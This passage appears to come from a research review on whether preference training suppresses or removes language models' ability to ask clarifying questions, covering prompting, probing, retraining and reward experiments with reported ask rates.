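If relabelling shows that the penalty lowered the ask rate, the model may have lost the ability to ask good questions, or it may still have it but seldom use it. Asking well involves noticing that a request has more than one likely meaning, writing a question that separates those meanings, and using the reply. Preference training could leave these skills intact and only make the model less likely to ask, in which case a better prompt or a little extra training might bring the behaviour back.

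Any test of whether the ability remains should include the checkpoint from before preference training. If neither that checkpoint nor the trained model can ask a useful clarifying question when instructed to, preference training didn't remove the ability, because the model didn't have it beforehand.

The simplest test is to instruct the model to ask questions. Shaikh and colleagues read 160 turns in which a human supporter had asked a question or acknowledged what the other person said, but GPT-3.5 had not. Based on the errors they found, they wrote a prompt instructing the model to ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what the other person said, as well as seek clarification. This is the prompt used in the earlier comparison with people.

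| Behaviour | Rate before | Rate with the prompt | Human rate | Kappa × 100 before | Kappa × 100 with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0% | 1.16% | 3.05% | 0 | −1.65 |
| Follow-up question | 10.76% | 42.32% | 27.87% | 12.47 | 26.41 |

The researchers conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but their test was too small to establish this for clarifying questions. The results for follow-up questions are more promising. The model asked far too many, but its agreement with the human supporter doubled, which suggests that it had some ability to judge when to ask that wasn't visible in its default behaviour. Neither result shows how preference training affected that ability, because the test didn't include an earlier checkpoint of GPT-3.5.

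Later prompting results show that a model can already be able to write useful questions but misjudge when to ask them. Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt called First Ask Then Answer, which tells a model to ask for what it needs before answering. On incomplete exam questions, the prompt raised the share of conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B obtained every missing detail from 21% to 50%, and accuracy rose from 33% to 49%.

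The model was much worse at deciding when clarifying questions were needed. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a version of the same prompt made Qwen2.5-7B ask for clarification on every question about a set of financial tables, whether clear or ambiguous. When a different prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Neither prompt got it to usefully distinguish between the two. The model might lack this ability, but another prompt could still do better.

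### Examples in the prompt

Showing the model what to do can work better than describing it. The auditor puts a few short example exchanges before the test request. In half of them an ambiguous request gets a clarifying question, and in the other half a clear request gets a direct answer. If every example contained a question, the model could copy the pattern and ask every time.

The examples should also cover different subjects from the test. Suppose a model sees four examples, including one where someone asks which Springfield a traveller means. It then asks which sport a user means by "football", but answers directly when the question specifies the NFL. It can't have learned about football, or much about ambiguity in general, from those four examples. More likely, it already had the ability and the examples made the behaviour more probable.

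To check whether a model is only copying the frequency of questions in the examples, the auditor can swap the responses so that the assistant in the examples asks questions about clear requests and answers ambiguous ones. A model that is only copying the frequency will behave the same way with both sets. Using more examples also weakens the inference that the ability remains, because a model may be able to learn the distinction from 100 examples. The auditor should give both checkpoints the same examples and measure how much the gap between their ask rates narrows.

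### Looking for ambiguity inside the model

A model might represent a request as ambiguous without acting on that ambiguity. To check for this, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate ambiguous requests from clear ones using the model's internal activity. They record that activity at the end of each request, before the model has written anything. After training, they test the probe on new requests about other subjects.

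Fein and colleagues used classifiers of this kind on reward models, but to detect hedges instead of ambiguous requests. The classifiers separated hedged from plain answers with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00. Removing a single direction lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, which is why their simple correction works for hedges. The same check would be sensible before trying to correct a penalty on clarifying questions.

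A probe for ambiguity can easily learn to detect length or dates instead, because the clear version of a request usually has an extra detail, such as a year. The auditor should also test the probe on longer requests that are still ambiguous, such as "Who was the highest paid football player in 2025?" If the probe marks these as clear, it isn't detecting ambiguity.

Suppose the probe works equally well on the model before and after preference training, while the rate of clarifying questions falls from 20% to 5%. The trained model would still contain information about ambiguity, which fits Su and Cardie's argument that training hides models' awareness of it. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could add the ambiguity direction to the model's activations on clear requests and see whether it starts asking questions, or remove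 the direction on ambiguous requests and see whether it stops.

Poor probe results are harder to interpret because the model may have lost the information or may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

### Brief retraining

An auditor can test whether the ability remains by measuring how quickly the model relearns it. The auditor trains the checkpoints from before and after preference training on a few hundred examples of good clarification and records how often each one asks as training proceeds. If the later checkpoint catches up with the earlier one after 50 examples, it probably still had most of the ability. If it needs thousands, and a model that was never good at asking learns just as fast, the ability may be gone.

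A model that still doesn't ask clarifying questions after retraining may learn to do so with further training. In the experiments on financial tables, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B for 84 steps on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification. Afterwards, it asked for clarification on 0% of both ambiguous and clear questions. After up to 300 further steps of reinforcement learning, it asked on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. An auditor who stopped after the first stage might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn to ask or had permanently lost the ability.

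Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, and if none of the five had ever contained a question, the rewards could not have taught the model to ask. It must therefore have asked occasionally during training, even though it asked no questions in the test before that stage. A model with an ask rate of zero in an evaluation can still have a small probability of asking, which training could increase.

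The supervised stage may have been too short or the examples unsuitable. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clarification made their model better at asking for clarification, but the model performed worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially health conversations. A retraining test should therefore use more than one method and check what else has changed.

### What rewards for useful questions achieve

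These results come from a method called CIGAsk, whose reward has three parts. The first rewards a correct final answer. The second rewards a question whose reply makes the correct answer more likely. The third uses labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. It adds 0.3 for asking when the request is ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 for not asking when it is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear. The researchers removed the second and third parts one at a time to find out what each did. The answer score measures how closely the words in the final answer match the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

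| Training | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for correct answers | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus reward for helpful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus ambiguity labels instead | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model asked very few questions when it was rewarded only for correct answers, even though questions improved the answers. The labels accounted for most of the difference in when the model asked, and the reward for helpful replies made its questions more useful. These results come from one training run, in which GPT-4o played a user who always knew what the request meant.

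A 26% ask rate on clear requests is also high, given that only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. With that mix, about 430 of the trained model's questions in the test would have been about clear requests and about 270 about ambiguous ones. On easier trivia questions from outside the training data, it asked only 5.6% of the time, so it hadn't learned to ask about everything.

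Zhao and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for asking about details missing from exam questions. The model obtained every missing detail in 67.9% of conversations, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Some of that accuracy gain did not come from asking, because the model's average accuracy on the four original sets of complete questions also rose, from about 56% to 74%. The increase in details obtained is therefore better evidence than the accuracy gain that the model had learned to ask.

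The model also learned to ask too many questions. On the small set of clear agent tasks, it answered directly 62.5% of the time, down from 100%. This is unsurprising, because its training questions all lacked information and the reward penalized early answers, so it had no examples where asking was unnecessary.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for marking its private reasoning and its clarifying question in the right format, and for the quality of the question, which an AI judge scored on criteria such as relevance and specificity. The model got no reward for completing the task. In conversations about bookings, the share of tasks completed rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. The researchers report that conversations did not get longer, which is some evidence against constant questioning. But they built the training conversations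 from the same dataset as the test, so the model may also have become more familiar with this kind of task. The completion rate also doesn't show how often the model asked questions when the request was clear.

### Why relearning doesn't reveal what training removed

These experiments show that models can learn to ask under a suitable reward, but not that earlier preference training had taken the ability away. A model that had never been able to tell when to ask could improve in the same way, as could one that had the ability but seldom used it. The researchers didn't vary the starting models' earlier training for any of the three methods, so there are no copies without preference training to compare those models with.

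The new rewards also supply information that ordinary preference data lacks, such as which requests are ambiguous and which details are missing. A model trained on these labels may be learning a skill for the first time. Preference training on labels that took later turns into account also raised ask rates, so preference pairs can teach asking, regardless of how an earlier set of pairs affected it.

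To test whether the penalty suppressed the behaviour or damaged the ability, researchers could give the same new training to three models from the relabelling test: the fine-tuned checkpoint, the copy trained on the original preferences and the copy trained with the penalty removed. Suppose the checkpoint and the copy trained without the penalty each need 100 examples to learn to ask questions on 80% of ambiguous prompts and fewer than 10% of clear ones. If the copy trained on the original preferences also needs about 100, the penalty mostly suppressed the behaviour. If it needs 2,000, the penalty did lasting damage to the ability, or at least made it much harder to recover.
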